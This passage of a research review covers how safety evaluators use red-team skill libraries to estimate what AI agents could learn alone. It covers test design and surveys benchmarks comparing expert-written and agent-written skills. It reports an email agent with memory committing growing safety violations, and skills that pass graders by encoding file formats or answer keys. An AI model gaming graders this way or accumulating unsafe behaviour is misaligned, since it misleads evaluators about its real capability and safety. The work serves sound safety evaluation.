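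The attacker's effort is an even less useful guide for estimating what an agent could learn alone. To make that estimate, the red team has to match the agent's own experience, and there is no obvious way to convert 2,000 tasks into weeks of expert work. An expert can write down in an hour what the agent might need 100 tasks to discover, but the agent may try things that no expert would have the patience for. DeepMind's objection to excess effort is also weaker here, because extra effort makes the dominance assumption more likely to hold.

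A reasonable compromise is to set the budget in advance and record the score on practice tasks along the way. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, more work would probably have raised it further. If it has leveled off, the library may be close to its best, or the team may have run out of ideas. A second team working independently could help tell which.

### Writing and revising the library

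For the bicycle wholesaler, the red team might write a skill for reconciling stock counts, with a script that compares them with deliveries. It might add a lesson to count the records before and after every merge, and a note that one old table is slow, so the agent should filter it by date first.

The red team shouldn't choose between versions of a skill by which one reads best. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell which of two skills would lead to better performance. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance, and only 15.8% of the time on pairs whose effects differed by at least 5%. In one example, the more useful skill named particular failures and gave working remedies, while the less useful one offered general advice about procedure. A database expert might judge better than the model did, but the result is a strong reason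 to test skills by running them.

How finely skill writers divide up a procedure may matter less than whether the agent has a skill at all. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested this on part of SkillsBench. Success rates were higher with a skill than without one, by 26.7 to 36.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18.0 to 26.0 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Changing the level of abstraction or adding a worked example had small, uncertain effects that varied by model. Skill writers' time is therefore probably better spent finding out what the agent doesn't know.

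The red team runs the agent on development tasks, which resemble the test tasks but don't count toward the score. It reads the records of these runs, identifies the most common causes of failure, revises the library and runs the agent again. If the agent never opened the right skill, the skill's description probably needs rewriting. If the agent followed the skill faithfully and still failed, the procedure may be wrong. Some failures, such as a crashed database server, have nothing to do with the library, and METR separates these spurious failures from real ones. AISI's protocol calls for a pilot study and for fixing egregious failures. AISI researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas.

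### Freezing the library and scoring it

Once the red team has finished writing the skill library, it freezes the library and tests the agent on tasks that the skill writers have not seen. Otherwise, the writers could keep adjusting the skills to suit the test.

Chettupalli and Dingari use cryptography to enforce this rule. The registry first records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The tester then commits to a secret number and to the rules of the test, including when it will stop. Later, a public source publishes a random value that nobody could have known when the tester committed, and software combines it with the secret number to generate the tasks. This prevents the author from writing the skill around the tasks and the tester from picking tasks after reading the skill.

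In live trials, this system rejected a skill in which the researchers had planted answers to public examples. The system can't stop a tester from leaking the secret number. A skill could also cover much of what the software can generate, so the registry has to check for that separately. An evaluator of the database agent could do something similar by writing software that fills the same tables with new parts and new errors. Having a colleague keep the test tasks away from the authors is simpler but weaker.

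The agent then attempts each task with and without the library. Evaluators should mix the two kinds of run in random order over the same period, since the provider may change the model between runs. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, every decision rule they tried accepted useless skills at least 65% of the time when new runs were compared with an outdated baseline.

Evaluators may also want to check the results as they arrive and stop early, but repeated checking makes a lucky streak more likely to pass as a real effect. With an ordinary statistical test repeated after every task, useless skills passed 20.0% to 34.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Chettupalli and Dingari avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the skill helps. In a simple version that always bets the same fraction, the stake changes like this:

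```
solved only with the skill:      stake × 1.25
solved only without the skill:   stake × 0.75
same result both ways:           stake unchanged
```

If the skill is useless, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Evaluators can therefore check after every task, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and still keep the error rate to 5%. In this simple version, 14 straight wins would be enough. The researchers' version adjusts the bet size as results come in.

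Trying many libraries on the test tasks causes a similar problem. In simulations, a useless skill passed at least once 42.4% of the time when its author submitted it 20 times, even though each test was sound by itself. A red team makes the same mistake if it tries 20 libraries and reports only the best score.

A sound test also needs many tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that confirming the benefit of a typical helpful SkillsBench skill would take 56 new tasks, but the benchmark provides 18 pairs of results per skill. The estimate is rough because it treats results from different agent configurations as if they came from different tasks.

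Passing such a test shows only that a library is better than none, and a safety evaluator needs to know more than that. Chettupalli and Dingari also allow a skill to be compared with an existing skill instead of with no skill. Evaluators could use this comparison to test directly whether the red team's library is better than the agent's own.

### The warm-memory study

Asgari and colleagues followed several of these steps in their experiment, in which a simulated expert graded an agent's early work. They used GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. In tau2-bench, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company under each company's rules. ACE's developers also used AppWorld.

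For each of these settings, the researchers set aside ten onboarding tasks. The agent attempted each task once, and the benchmark's pass-or-fail result served as the expert's verdict. ACE's Reflector and Curator turned the attempts and verdicts into a playbook. The agent began its scored tasks with that playbook and kept updating it, but now had to judge its own work.

The researchers compared this agent with one whose playbook started empty and with a plain agent that had no playbook. All three attempted the same tasks in five repeats. Each repeat had 25 new tasks from each benchmark and began with any earlier memory from scored tasks wiped. The average success rates were:

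| Agent | tau2-bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Playbook that started empty | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| Playbook from ten graded tasks | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |

The seeded agent beat the plain agent by 7.6 points, a statistically significant difference. It beat the agent that started with an empty playbook by only 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to 10.2, so seeding may have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

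The whole advantage came from tau2-bench. Asgari and colleagues suggest that an agent in AppWorld can already learn a lot about its success by seeing whether its code runs. A customer-service agent in tau2-bench can break a company rule without noticing, so an expert's verdict should be more informative. This is plausible, but the gain on tau2-bench wasn't statistically significant either.

Further runs in an appendix make the benefit look even less certain. The researchers' own version of ACE, which rewrote the whole playbook after every task, scored 81.6% with an empty playbook, 80.8% with a seeded playbook it could not change, and 78.8% when it could revise the seeded playbook using its own judgment. Another variant, which only added entries, started empty and reached 83.6%, almost the same as the seeded agent in the main comparison. Most of these differences are within the noise, but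 they suggest that how an agent manages its notes can matter as much as whether an expert helped start them.

The researchers also used the expert's ten grades to improve a competing method, in which the model writes its own checks for a finished task and tries again if its first attempt fails them. This method scored 82.4% without the grades and 84.4% when the researchers used them to adjust the checks. The researchers did not equalize costs, and the checks and second attempts used extra computing.

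The study provides limited evidence about adversarial seeding. The playbook contained no expert-written skills, so it was probably much weaker than what a red team might produce. The agent that started empty also had only a short run of tasks to catch up. The study does offer a workable set of controls, with matched tasks and repeated runs.

### The comparison arms

A full test of the database agent would run six versions of it on the same unseen tasks:

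| Version | What the agent gets | What the comparison helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Empty state | No skills or notes | What a cold-start test would report |
| Self-accumulated state | The library it built within the learning budget | How far it got alone |
| Frozen seeded state | The red team's library, which it cannot change | How much the red team's material adds |
| Revisable seeded state | The same library, which it can edit as it works | Whether its edits improve or damage the library |
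| Irrelevant text | Skills on an unrelated subject, equal in length and format | Whether any skill-like text changes the score |
| Equal computing budget | No library, but as much computing as the seeded agent uses | Whether extra computing would do as well |

The self-accumulated version takes the most resources to build because the agent has to work through its whole learning budget first. Evaluators should run several copies, since one that meets the tasks in a different order might write better notes. They should freeze each copy's library at the end and look at the best result as well as the average. Testing the best copy again on fresh tasks would show whether it was just lucky.

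Replacing the library with irrelevant text tests whether the library's content matters. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) made this comparison on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a skill for each of four types of work, such as cleaning data and writing database queries. Huang then made skills about setting up office supplies, each within 1% of the original's length. The models succeeded 67.5% of the time with the data-science skills, 66.9% with the office-supply skills and 68.3% with neither.

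These results suggest that the generated advice added almost nothing, and that extra text of this length did little harm. They are weaker evidence about a red team's library, because a model wrote each skill in one session, nobody revised it, and the agents had only one try at each task. Huang also included no expert-written skill to show that a useful skill would improve results on these tasks.

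Irrelevant text can also improve an agent's results. In Chettupalli and Dingari's live trials, one placebo skill raised the pass rate enough for the system to accept it. A placebo for the database agent should therefore cover a subject far from databases, since even general advice to check one's work might help.

The red team includes the equal-budget version because a library uses computing as well as providing information. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) compared a plain web agent with three methods that build skills or memory during a test. They gave the plain agent up to 15 steps per task instead of ten and removed duplicate text from the pages it read. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic website tasks, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with each of the three models. With Gemini 3 Flash,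 it succeeded on 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task, while the best of the other methods succeeded on 41.0% and used about 107,000.

Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on steps matches the budgets only approximately. Their result also applies more directly to self-accumulated libraries, which agents have to use tokens to write. An agent with a frozen seeded library uses tokens only to find and read what it needs, because the red team has already written the library.

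### Total effect and effect at equal budget

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, gives definitions that help to interpret these comparisons. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so Zhang starts with its average result on each task. Write μ(x) for that average on task x. The total effect of a library is then:

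```
total effect = average over all tasks x of
               [ μ(x) with the library − μ(x) without it ]
```

If the library raises the success rate from 50% to 80% on one task and lowers it from 50% to 40% on another, its total effect, averaged over the two tasks, is a gain of 10 percentage points. This includes the effect of any extra computing the library causes the agent to use.

The effect at equal budget instead shows whether the library is the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Zhang says evaluators must set the limit in advance and state how each version may use it. They can't just compare runs that happened to use the same amount, because the library itself affects how much the agent uses.

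Suppose the database agent solves 35% of its tasks with an empty library and 50% with the seeded one, but uses 1.5 times as much computing with the seeded library. Given that extra computing and no library, it solves 47%. The library's total effect is 15 points, but its effect at equal budget is only three. Someone deciding whether to pay for the library would care most about the three points, while a safety evaluator would care more about the 50%, since the agent can reach it whatever the cause. The evaluator should also notice that the original test underestimated the agent mostly because it gave the agent too little computing.

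Both effects are measured over all the tasks, including those on which the agent never opens a skill. Zhang shows that counting only the tasks on which it opens one can be badly misleading. For example, an agent might succeed half the time with or without a useless library, but happen to open a skill only in the runs that succeed. On the tasks where it opens a skill, it succeeds every time with the library, while separate runs of those tasks without the library succeed half the time. The useless library therefore appears to add 50 points.

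Zhang also recommends a comparison in which the agent sees the names and descriptions of the skills but can't open them. The descriptions alone may change how the agent works. A red team could use this comparison to tell whether the procedures themselves have any additional effect.

### Matched runs without memory

An agent's score may change over months for reasons unrelated to its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* demonstrates this with 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, dating from before the energy company collapsed. An email agent with memory committed more and more safety violations as it worked through the emails, but violations also accumulated for an agent without memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive, so a graph of only the first agent's violations over time would have overstated the effect of memory.

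To separate the two, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They tested each copy on the same 40 requests and didn't let the agent store anything from the test. For each request, they also ran the same model with the same settings and no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the one without memory behaved safely, and the unsafe content could have come from something the agent had retrieved. In two simulated offices, the rate of such violations rose to about 30% to 50% for some types of memory that searched widely through old material. It stayed at around 10% to 20% for a type that favored recent material.

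The same design would work for measuring capability. Evaluators could save the database agent's library after every 200 tasks and test each copy on the same unseen problems, alongside a matched agent with no library. This would show how quickly the agent was learning and whether it was still improving when the budget ran out.

To measure capability, evaluators shouldn't count only the tasks that the agent solved with its library and failed without it. If a useless library leaves the success rate at 50%, a single pair of independent runs will still show this pattern a quarter of the time. The agent will fail with the library and succeed without it just as often, so evaluators need to subtract those tasks from the count and repeat the runs. They can then read the records of tasks whose outcomes changed to see whether the agent used the library.

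## Do expert-written skills beat those that agents write for themselves?

Expert-written skills beat self-written ones in most published comparisons. They usually raise an agent's success rate considerably, while skills that an agent writes for itself often add nothing. But the agents in those comparisons mostly wrote their skills before trying the tasks. Agents that write skills after practicing do better, and in one study their skills beat human-written ones on tasks the agent could already sometimes solve.

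These studies come closest to testing the dominance assumption that a red team's library performs at least as well as any the agent could build alone. They mainly use coding, science and office tasks, so applying their results to dangerous capabilities requires extrapolation.

### How much expert-written skills help

SkillsBench is the best-known of these tests. For its current version, Li and colleagues ran agents on 87 tasks in fields ranging from software engineering to finance and cybersecurity. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, and ran each on every task three times without skills and three times with skills that contributors had supplied and reviewers had checked. The average success rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them.

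Skills raised scores in all 18 configurations, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest score without skills and gained the least, 4.1 percentage points. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained the most, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in two harnesses without skills, but skills added 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and only 11.1 in the open-source OpenHands. A red team that tries its library in one harness could therefore misjudge how well the same model would perform in another.

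Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between strong and weak agents, because an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain, a measure they took from research on physics teaching. It gives the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

```
normalized gain = (success with skills − success without skills)
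                  / (100% − success without skills)
```

For example, GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, succeeded 46.8% of the time without skills and 66.5% with them:

```
(66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%
```

The skills thus closed a little over a third of the gap between this agent and a perfect score. The average across all 18 configurations was 25.5% of the gap. One drawback of this measure is that it treats a rise from 90% to 95% the same as a rise from 10% to 55%, since both close half the gap. For a safety evaluator, the score with skills still matters more than the gain.

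The benefit also varied widely across tasks. On the ten tasks where skills helped most, success rose by an average of 67 points, and those ten account for nearly half of the overall gain. The other 77 tasks gained an average of about 10 points.

One of the ten tasks asked agents to find flood-prone measuring stations in data from the US Geological Survey. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the probability distribution the Survey uses for flood frequencies and explained which functions to call, they succeeded in 68.5%. However, an agent that analyzed river data for months might well find this standard method by itself, so the large gain does not show that agents could not have learned it without an expert.

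### Keeping the answers out of the skills

The results would mean little if the skills contained the answers, so Li and colleagues require each skill to cover a class of tasks. They forbid file names, constants, expected outputs or exact command sequences from the task the skill will help with. Writers must also prepare skills independently of the task's specification. A checking program built on Claude Code looks for violations, and human reviewers then examine what passes. Of 400 candidate tasks, 87 passed the whole process.

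These filters should stop plain copying, but they don't catch subtler help. Li and colleagues examined records from the ten tasks with the largest gains to see what the skills had contributed. Some skills stated the exact file format that the grading program checked, or a property that it required of a correct answer. Such details can apply to a whole class of tasks, as the rules require, but they help the agent pass the grader's checks as well as do the work. An agent whose users kept rejecting its files would probably learn the right format too, so a red team can include such details. It should record which entries contain them, though, because the score depends partly on these details.

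The choice of tasks favors the experts more than any leak does. The benchmark's guidelines exclude tasks that agents can solve without procedural guidance and call for tasks that become much easier with skills. Reviewers ran agents with and without skills before accepting a task. The researchers also took their skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

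This is reasonable in a benchmark about how skills work, and a red team would want good skills as well. But the average gain of 16.6 points was measured with excellent skills on tasks that suit them. Reviewers accepted tasks partly because the expert's skill was useful there, which also puts skills written by the agents at a disadvantage.

### When an expert's skill gets in the way

Even with this selection, skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared records of the same tasks with and without skills and found three recurring problems. In a task about adaptive cruise control, the skill recommended a rigorous but heavy optimization procedure, and agents missed simpler ways to get a valid answer. In a task about translating a program from Python to Scala, agents followed a generic recipe instead of their own better approach. In some security tasks,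 the skill steered agents toward tools they couldn't debug.

The explanations are plausible, but the drops are small. The largest was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, and on some tasks the difference was a single run. Many of these results could be due to chance. A red team can still guard against the problem by following Li and colleagues' advice to state in each skill when it applies and to include a simpler method to fall back on.

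Larger libraries did not help more. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, while tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Length showed a similar pattern:

| Tasks, by length of their skill text | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Second-shortest quarter | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
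| Most of the longer half | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Longest 5% or so | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. The data are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because the groups contain different tasks, and the group with the longest skills has only five. People may write longer skills for tasks that are harder to explain. Settling the question would require testing short and long versions of the same skill on the same tasks. A red team can do this with few resources, and should, because experts trying to write the strongest possible library will be tempted to include everything.

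### Writing the manual before doing the job

Li and colleagues also had three configurations write their own skills. All three did worse with them than with no skills at all:

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

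Agents using skills they had written themselves scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills, and 26 to 36 points lower than agents with expert-written skills. These results are weaker evidence for the dominance assumption than they appear, because the agents wrote their skills in a way very unlike learning on the job.

Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent read the task, could inspect its files, and had a skill from Anthropic on how to write skills. It was told to write skills that would be useful for this type of task, without solving the task itself. In the second session, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with only the new skills to help it. The agent that wrote the skills therefore never tried the task or found out whether its advice worked.

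Li and colleagues read some of the records to find out why the scores fell, and much of what they found had little to do with the quality of the advice. In ten of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they audited, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, the skill writing and the task solving took place in the same workspace, and the writing sometimes interfered with the solving. In one such run, the writer produced a correct 3D model file while preparing its skill but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task. The run ended before the solver produced its own file.

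Some of the advice was wrong, however. For a task about a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimeters and supplied a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. An expert's skill for the same task included a warning against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the grading program to also accept answers based on millimeters, so the task may have been ambiguous.

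The clearest success for a self-written skill was no more encouraging. In a task about a web page whose layout jumped around, runs with the agent's skill always succeeded and runs with the expert's never did. The agent had written its skill while working in the same environment that the grader would check. The skill was an answer key for that one page, naming the components at fault and listing every label the grader would look for.

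An earlier version of the SkillsBench paper, from February 2026, has different figures that people still quote. Across 84 tasks and seven configurations, expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points on the five configurations that could use them. In the current version, the gain from expert-written skills is almost the same, but the loss from self-written ones is much larger. The researchers changed both the models and the procedure between versions, so the larger loss doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

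*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for investment management, found the same pattern. It tested nine models on 12 kinds of task, such as building a portfolio, estimating losses in a market crash and calculating figures from company filings, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Excluding one model that scored zero on everything, the average was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with expert-written skills and 0.371 with skills that the agents wrote.

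The agents in this test also wrote their skills without practice. They had 12 turns to write one to three documents, read them back and solve the task, and they got no feedback on whether earlier answers were right. The median run used about 40,000 tokens with self-written skills and 20,000 without skills. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.330 to 0.398 with its own skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.534 to 0.488. Bek and colleagues say that self-written skills may still be useful if agents can keep, test and correct them over many tasks, which their benchmark did not cover.

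The expert's advantage in FinSkillBench came partly from software. Each expert package contained written advice and tested programs, and the agents in the other two groups had neither. Bek and colleagues had noticed that models often set up a calculation correctly but made small errors when copying a table of 900 numbers into it, and those errors changed the answer. The expert's programs read the numbers directly. Expert skills added 0.278 to the average score in portfolio construction, where such calculations matter most, but only 0.054 in the analysis of company accounts. They added nothing when the task was to read standard figures out of filings.

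Bek and colleagues suggest separating the effect of the advice from that of the programs by testing agents with both, with each alone and with neither. A red team doesn't need to separate them to get a high score, since a skill may include scripts. But it needs to ask whether the agent could have written and tested such programs itself, and a coding agent with time to practice quite possibly could.

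So neither benchmark gave agents any experience to write about. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SkillsBench for this and has agents practice first.

### Learning from a few practice tasks

SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks in 30 families of six. Each family is built around one procedure, such as resolving conflicts between software packages or extracting fields from an invoice. The first three tasks in a family are for learning. The first is a typical case, the second exposes something that a simple procedure would miss, and the third changes the surface details. After each attempt, a separate model call is given a condensed record of what the agent did and detailed results from the grading program. The model can then write a skill, revise one or leave the library alone.

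The researchers then freeze the library and give the agent the family's three deployment tasks, which are harder. One makes the need for the skill less obvious by placing it within a broader request. Another offers a shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and the last requires the agent to combine several skills. This test is much closer to the question behind seeding, because the agent has to apply what it learned from old tasks to new ones.

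Lei and colleagues ran ten models in three harnesses. Without skills, the models succeeded on an average of about 34.7% of the deployment tasks. The other versions compared with that as follows:

| What the agent had | Average change on deployment tasks, in points |
|---|---|
| Human-edited skills that it could not change | −2.44 |
| Human-edited skills, revised after failed practice attempts | −0.67 |
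| Human-edited skills, revised after every practice attempt | +0.78 |
| Its own skills, written before any practice | −2.56 |
| Its own skills, written after the first attempt and revised after failures | −2.56 |
| Its own skills, revised after every practice attempt | +0.44 |
| Condensed records of its practice attempts, with no skills | about +2.9 |

Fixed human-edited skills helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt seven. Skills that an agent wrote and kept revising did slightly better than these fixed skills, which is the opposite of what SkillsBench found.

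But an AI tool drafted these skills, and people then edited them to cover the typical case and leave out what the later tasks required, so they were not an expert's best work. The skill for retrying a failed web request, for example, covers only a simple loop with a fixed delay. Lei and colleagues left these gaps on purpose, to give the agents something to learn. A red team trying to write the strongest possible library would fill them, so the result is very weak evidence of what such a library could do. It does show that a sound but incomplete procedure can be worse than none when the task goes beyond it.

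SkillsBench favors expert-written skills by selecting tasks on which they are useful, while SkillEvolBench disadvantages the human-edited skill by testing agents on difficulties deliberately left out of it. This difference in task selection probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

The differences within SkillEvolBench are also small. It has 90 deployment tasks, so the gap between fixed human-edited skills and constantly revised self-written ones is two or three tasks per model. Results varied far more between individual models. GPT-5.4 gained 6.7 points from human-edited skills that it kept revising, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.3.

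In the raw-records version, the agent retrieved condensed accounts of its earlier attempts at the same family of tasks instead of writing a skill. This version had the highest average on the deployment tasks, and for most models it beat most kinds of skill. Lei and colleagues infer that turning an attempt into a general procedure throws away details that would have been useful later. Some self-written skills also fitted the practice tasks too closely. When Claude Opus 4.6 revised its skills after failures, its success rate on the practice tasks rose from 44.4% at the first attempt to 48.9% when it repeated them, but its success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 points lower than without skills.

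Storing more material in the skills did not fix this. In one variant, every revision had to add or update a script, reference document or other supporting file. The libraries grew, but the average change was zero for skills revised from human-edited ones and −1.11 points for self-written ones.

A seeded library of only polished procedures might therefore leave out the most useful material. Many harnesses keep an agent's records, so an agent working alone would have them to consult. The red team could run the agent on practice tasks and add the best records to the seeded state alongside the team's own skills. It should also test the revisable seeded state, because revising after every attempt turned a loss into a small gain.

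### When agents write from more experience

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* gave agents more than three practice tasks per skill to learn from, and its results are better. The researchers used five existing benchmarks, covering household tasks in a text-based simulation, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and the use of software tools. They split each benchmark in half. An agent worked through the first half, and a model then read the records of its successes and failures, listed the patterns in each record and merged them into a single skill. The agent used that skill on the unseen tasks in the other half.

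Six models did the tasks, and five of them also wrote the skills. Skills improved performance in 75% of the 150 combinations of agent, writer and benchmark, and worsened it in nearly all the others. They hurt performance most often on the household tasks, in 47% of combinations, and least often on the spreadsheet and software tasks, in 13%.

The 25 cases in which the same model did the work and wrote the skill are the most relevant for estimating what an agent could learn alone. The skill helped in 19 of them, hurt in five and made no difference in one, and the average gain was about 2.4 points. So agents can learn something useful from their own work, but a single round of writing gave them a modest improvement.

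A skill sometimes helped an agent much more when a different model wrote it from the same records. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.2% of the time without a skill. A skill it wrote from its own records added 4.3 percentage points, while one that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from those records added 14.7. Flash-Lite was the best skill writer for this benchmark, even though its own success rate on the tasks was only 25.0%.

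Given this result, red teams can supplement human experts by asking several models to write skills from the agent's practice runs, then testing which skills work. The result also supports the dominance assumption, since the red team can choose among writers while an agent working alone may have only itself. But an agent that tried many versions of its notes and kept the best might reduce that advantage.

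The researchers also varied how many successes and failures the writer saw. Records that were mostly successes worked best for software repair, while records with many failures worked best for the household tasks, where a failed attempt often reveals an action that the simulation doesn't allow. Skills written from failures alone did worst overall. An agent seems to need some successes before it can write useful advice, which is a problem for tasks it can't yet do.

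No human expert wrote skills for this study, so it shows that self-written skills can beat an empty library on new tasks, but not whether they can match a red team's. The evidence on that comes from a study that reuses the SkillsBench tasks and lets the agent attempt them before it writes skills.

### Where an agent's own skills won

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name, developed at ByteDance, that manages its own skills. It writes a skill when it needs one, tests it, repairs it if the tests fail, and keeps notes on how well each skill has worked. The researchers ran the agent with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks, first without skills. For each task with a successful attempt, the agent turned the record of that attempt into a skill, then tried the task five more times with it.

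MUSE-Autoskill wrote usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with the benchmark's human-written ones. This is the best published evidence that expert-written skills aren't always better than agent-written ones.

The restriction to 47 tasks makes a great deal of difference, though. Lin and colleagues also report results for all 75, counting a task as zero if the agent had no skill for it, and on that measure the human-written skills won by 59.7% to 53.4%. The score on the remaining 28 tasks follows from the two averages:

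| Skills | 47 tasks with a self-written skill | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Human-written | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |
| Self-written | 85.2% | counted as 0% | 53.4% |

Without skills, the agent scored zero on the 28 tasks, so it had no success to learn from and wrote no skill. With human-written skills, it scored about 24%. The agent's own skills were therefore better at making it reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, while the human-written skills let it do tasks it had never managed alone. For a safety evaluation, the 28 tasks are arguably more important, because someone relying on a cold-start test would conclude that the agent can't do them.

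The table also suggests that a red team should use both kinds of skill. A library with the agent's own skills for the 47 tasks and human-written ones for the rest would have scored about 62%, more than either kind achieved alone. It may make sense to let the agent practice first, keep the skills that work, and have experts write skills for the tasks it still fails.

However, the four-point win on the 47 tasks may exaggerate the benefit of agent-written skills, because the agent wrote each skill after solving a task and then took the same task again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They inspected all 50 skill packages and found none that contained the expected answers, but some had file names, folder paths or ranges of numbers from the original attempt. SkillsBench forbids that kind of detail in the human-written skills, so the difference in rules favored the agent.

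A skill that the agent wrote from a single attempt could also lower its success rate. On a heating and cooling control task, the agent succeeded in 80% of its runs without a skill and 20% with the skill it had written. Its successful attempt had used a calibration method that happened to suit that run's data, and the agent, following the skill, repeated the method when the data varied.

MUSE-Autoskill's skills also helped a different agent. Lin and colleagues gave them to Hermes, which was also running GPT-5.5, for the same 47 tasks. Hermes scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with the human-written ones and 82.8% with those from MUSE-Autoskill. The skills evidently contained information that another agent could use, although Hermes was tested on the same tasks that they came from.

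The two other agents that wrote skills in this study did not beat the human authors. On the tasks for which it had written skills, Codex scored 75.8% with its own and 76.6% with the human-written ones. Claude Code, which the researchers ran with GPT-5.5 instead of an Anthropic model, scored 75.5% with its own and 77.8% with the human-written ones. The win therefore depended on how MUSE-Autoskill builds and tests skills, and the researchers who reported it had designed that system.

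The original SkillsBench study also ran Codex with GPT-5.5, which allows a useful comparison. There, Codex wrote skills before attempting the tasks, and its success rate fell by 11.3 points. When it wrote them after a successful attempt, its rate rose by 2.7 points, even with every task that lacked a skill counted as zero. The two studies used different tasks and procedures, and the second figure benefits from repeating the same tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that writing skills too early contributed a lot to the poor results in SkillsBench.

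Human-written skills also did much better than agent-written ones on a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, which has 100 problems based on 20 kinds of task and is meant to test whether agents can keep acquiring skills. MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% without skills, 48% with skills it wrote itself and 72% with human-written ones. Codex gained one point from its own skills and Claude Code gained four, while both gained about 30 from the human-written ones.

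### How close these tests come to long accumulation

The wholesaler's database agent in the earlier example had 2,000 tasks to learn from, far more than any agent in these studies had. In SkillsBench and FinSkillBench, agents wrote skills without first completing any tasks. In SkillEvolBench, they had three practice tasks for each skill, and in MUSE-Autoskill, each SkillsBench skill came from one successful attempt. The agents in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* had half a benchmark to work through, but the writer produced its skill in one go, and nobody revised it after seeing how it performed.

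The skills that agents wrote for themselves improved with more practice and feedback, at least in a rough comparison between studies. This trend may not continue, because SkillEvolBench showed that extra material can make a library worse. But the experts' large margins in SkillsBench and FinSkillBench come from the conditions least like real skill accumulation, so they probably exaggerate the experts' advantage over an agent with months of experience.

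None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or any model released after it. A newer model might learn more from the same practice and might need less help from the expert, so evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for each new model instead of relying on a margin measured on older ones.

| Study | Who wrote the skills | Feedback for the agent's own writing | Which state won | Does it resemble long accumulation? |
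|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Human contributors; agents that had not attempted the task | None | Expert-written skills, by 26 to 36 points over self-written ones | No |
| Bek and colleagues | Human experts, who also supplied programs; agents in the middle of a task | None | Expert-written skills, by 0.528 to 0.371 | No, because agents wrote new skills for every task |
| Lei and colleagues | An AI tool with human editors, who left gaps on purpose; models that read the agent's practice records | Detailed grading results after each practice task | Raw records of past attempts, by a few points | Slightly, with three practice tasks per skill and new tasks afterward |
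| *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* | Models that read the agent's practice records; no human experts | Records marked as successes or failures | Model-written skills beat no skills in 75% of combinations | Partly, with more practice and new tasks, but only one round of writing |
| Lin and colleagues, on SkillsBench tasks | Human contributors; agents that had solved the task | A successful attempt, plus tests of the new skill | Self-written skills on 47 tasks; human-written skills on all 75 | No, because the agent repeated the same task |

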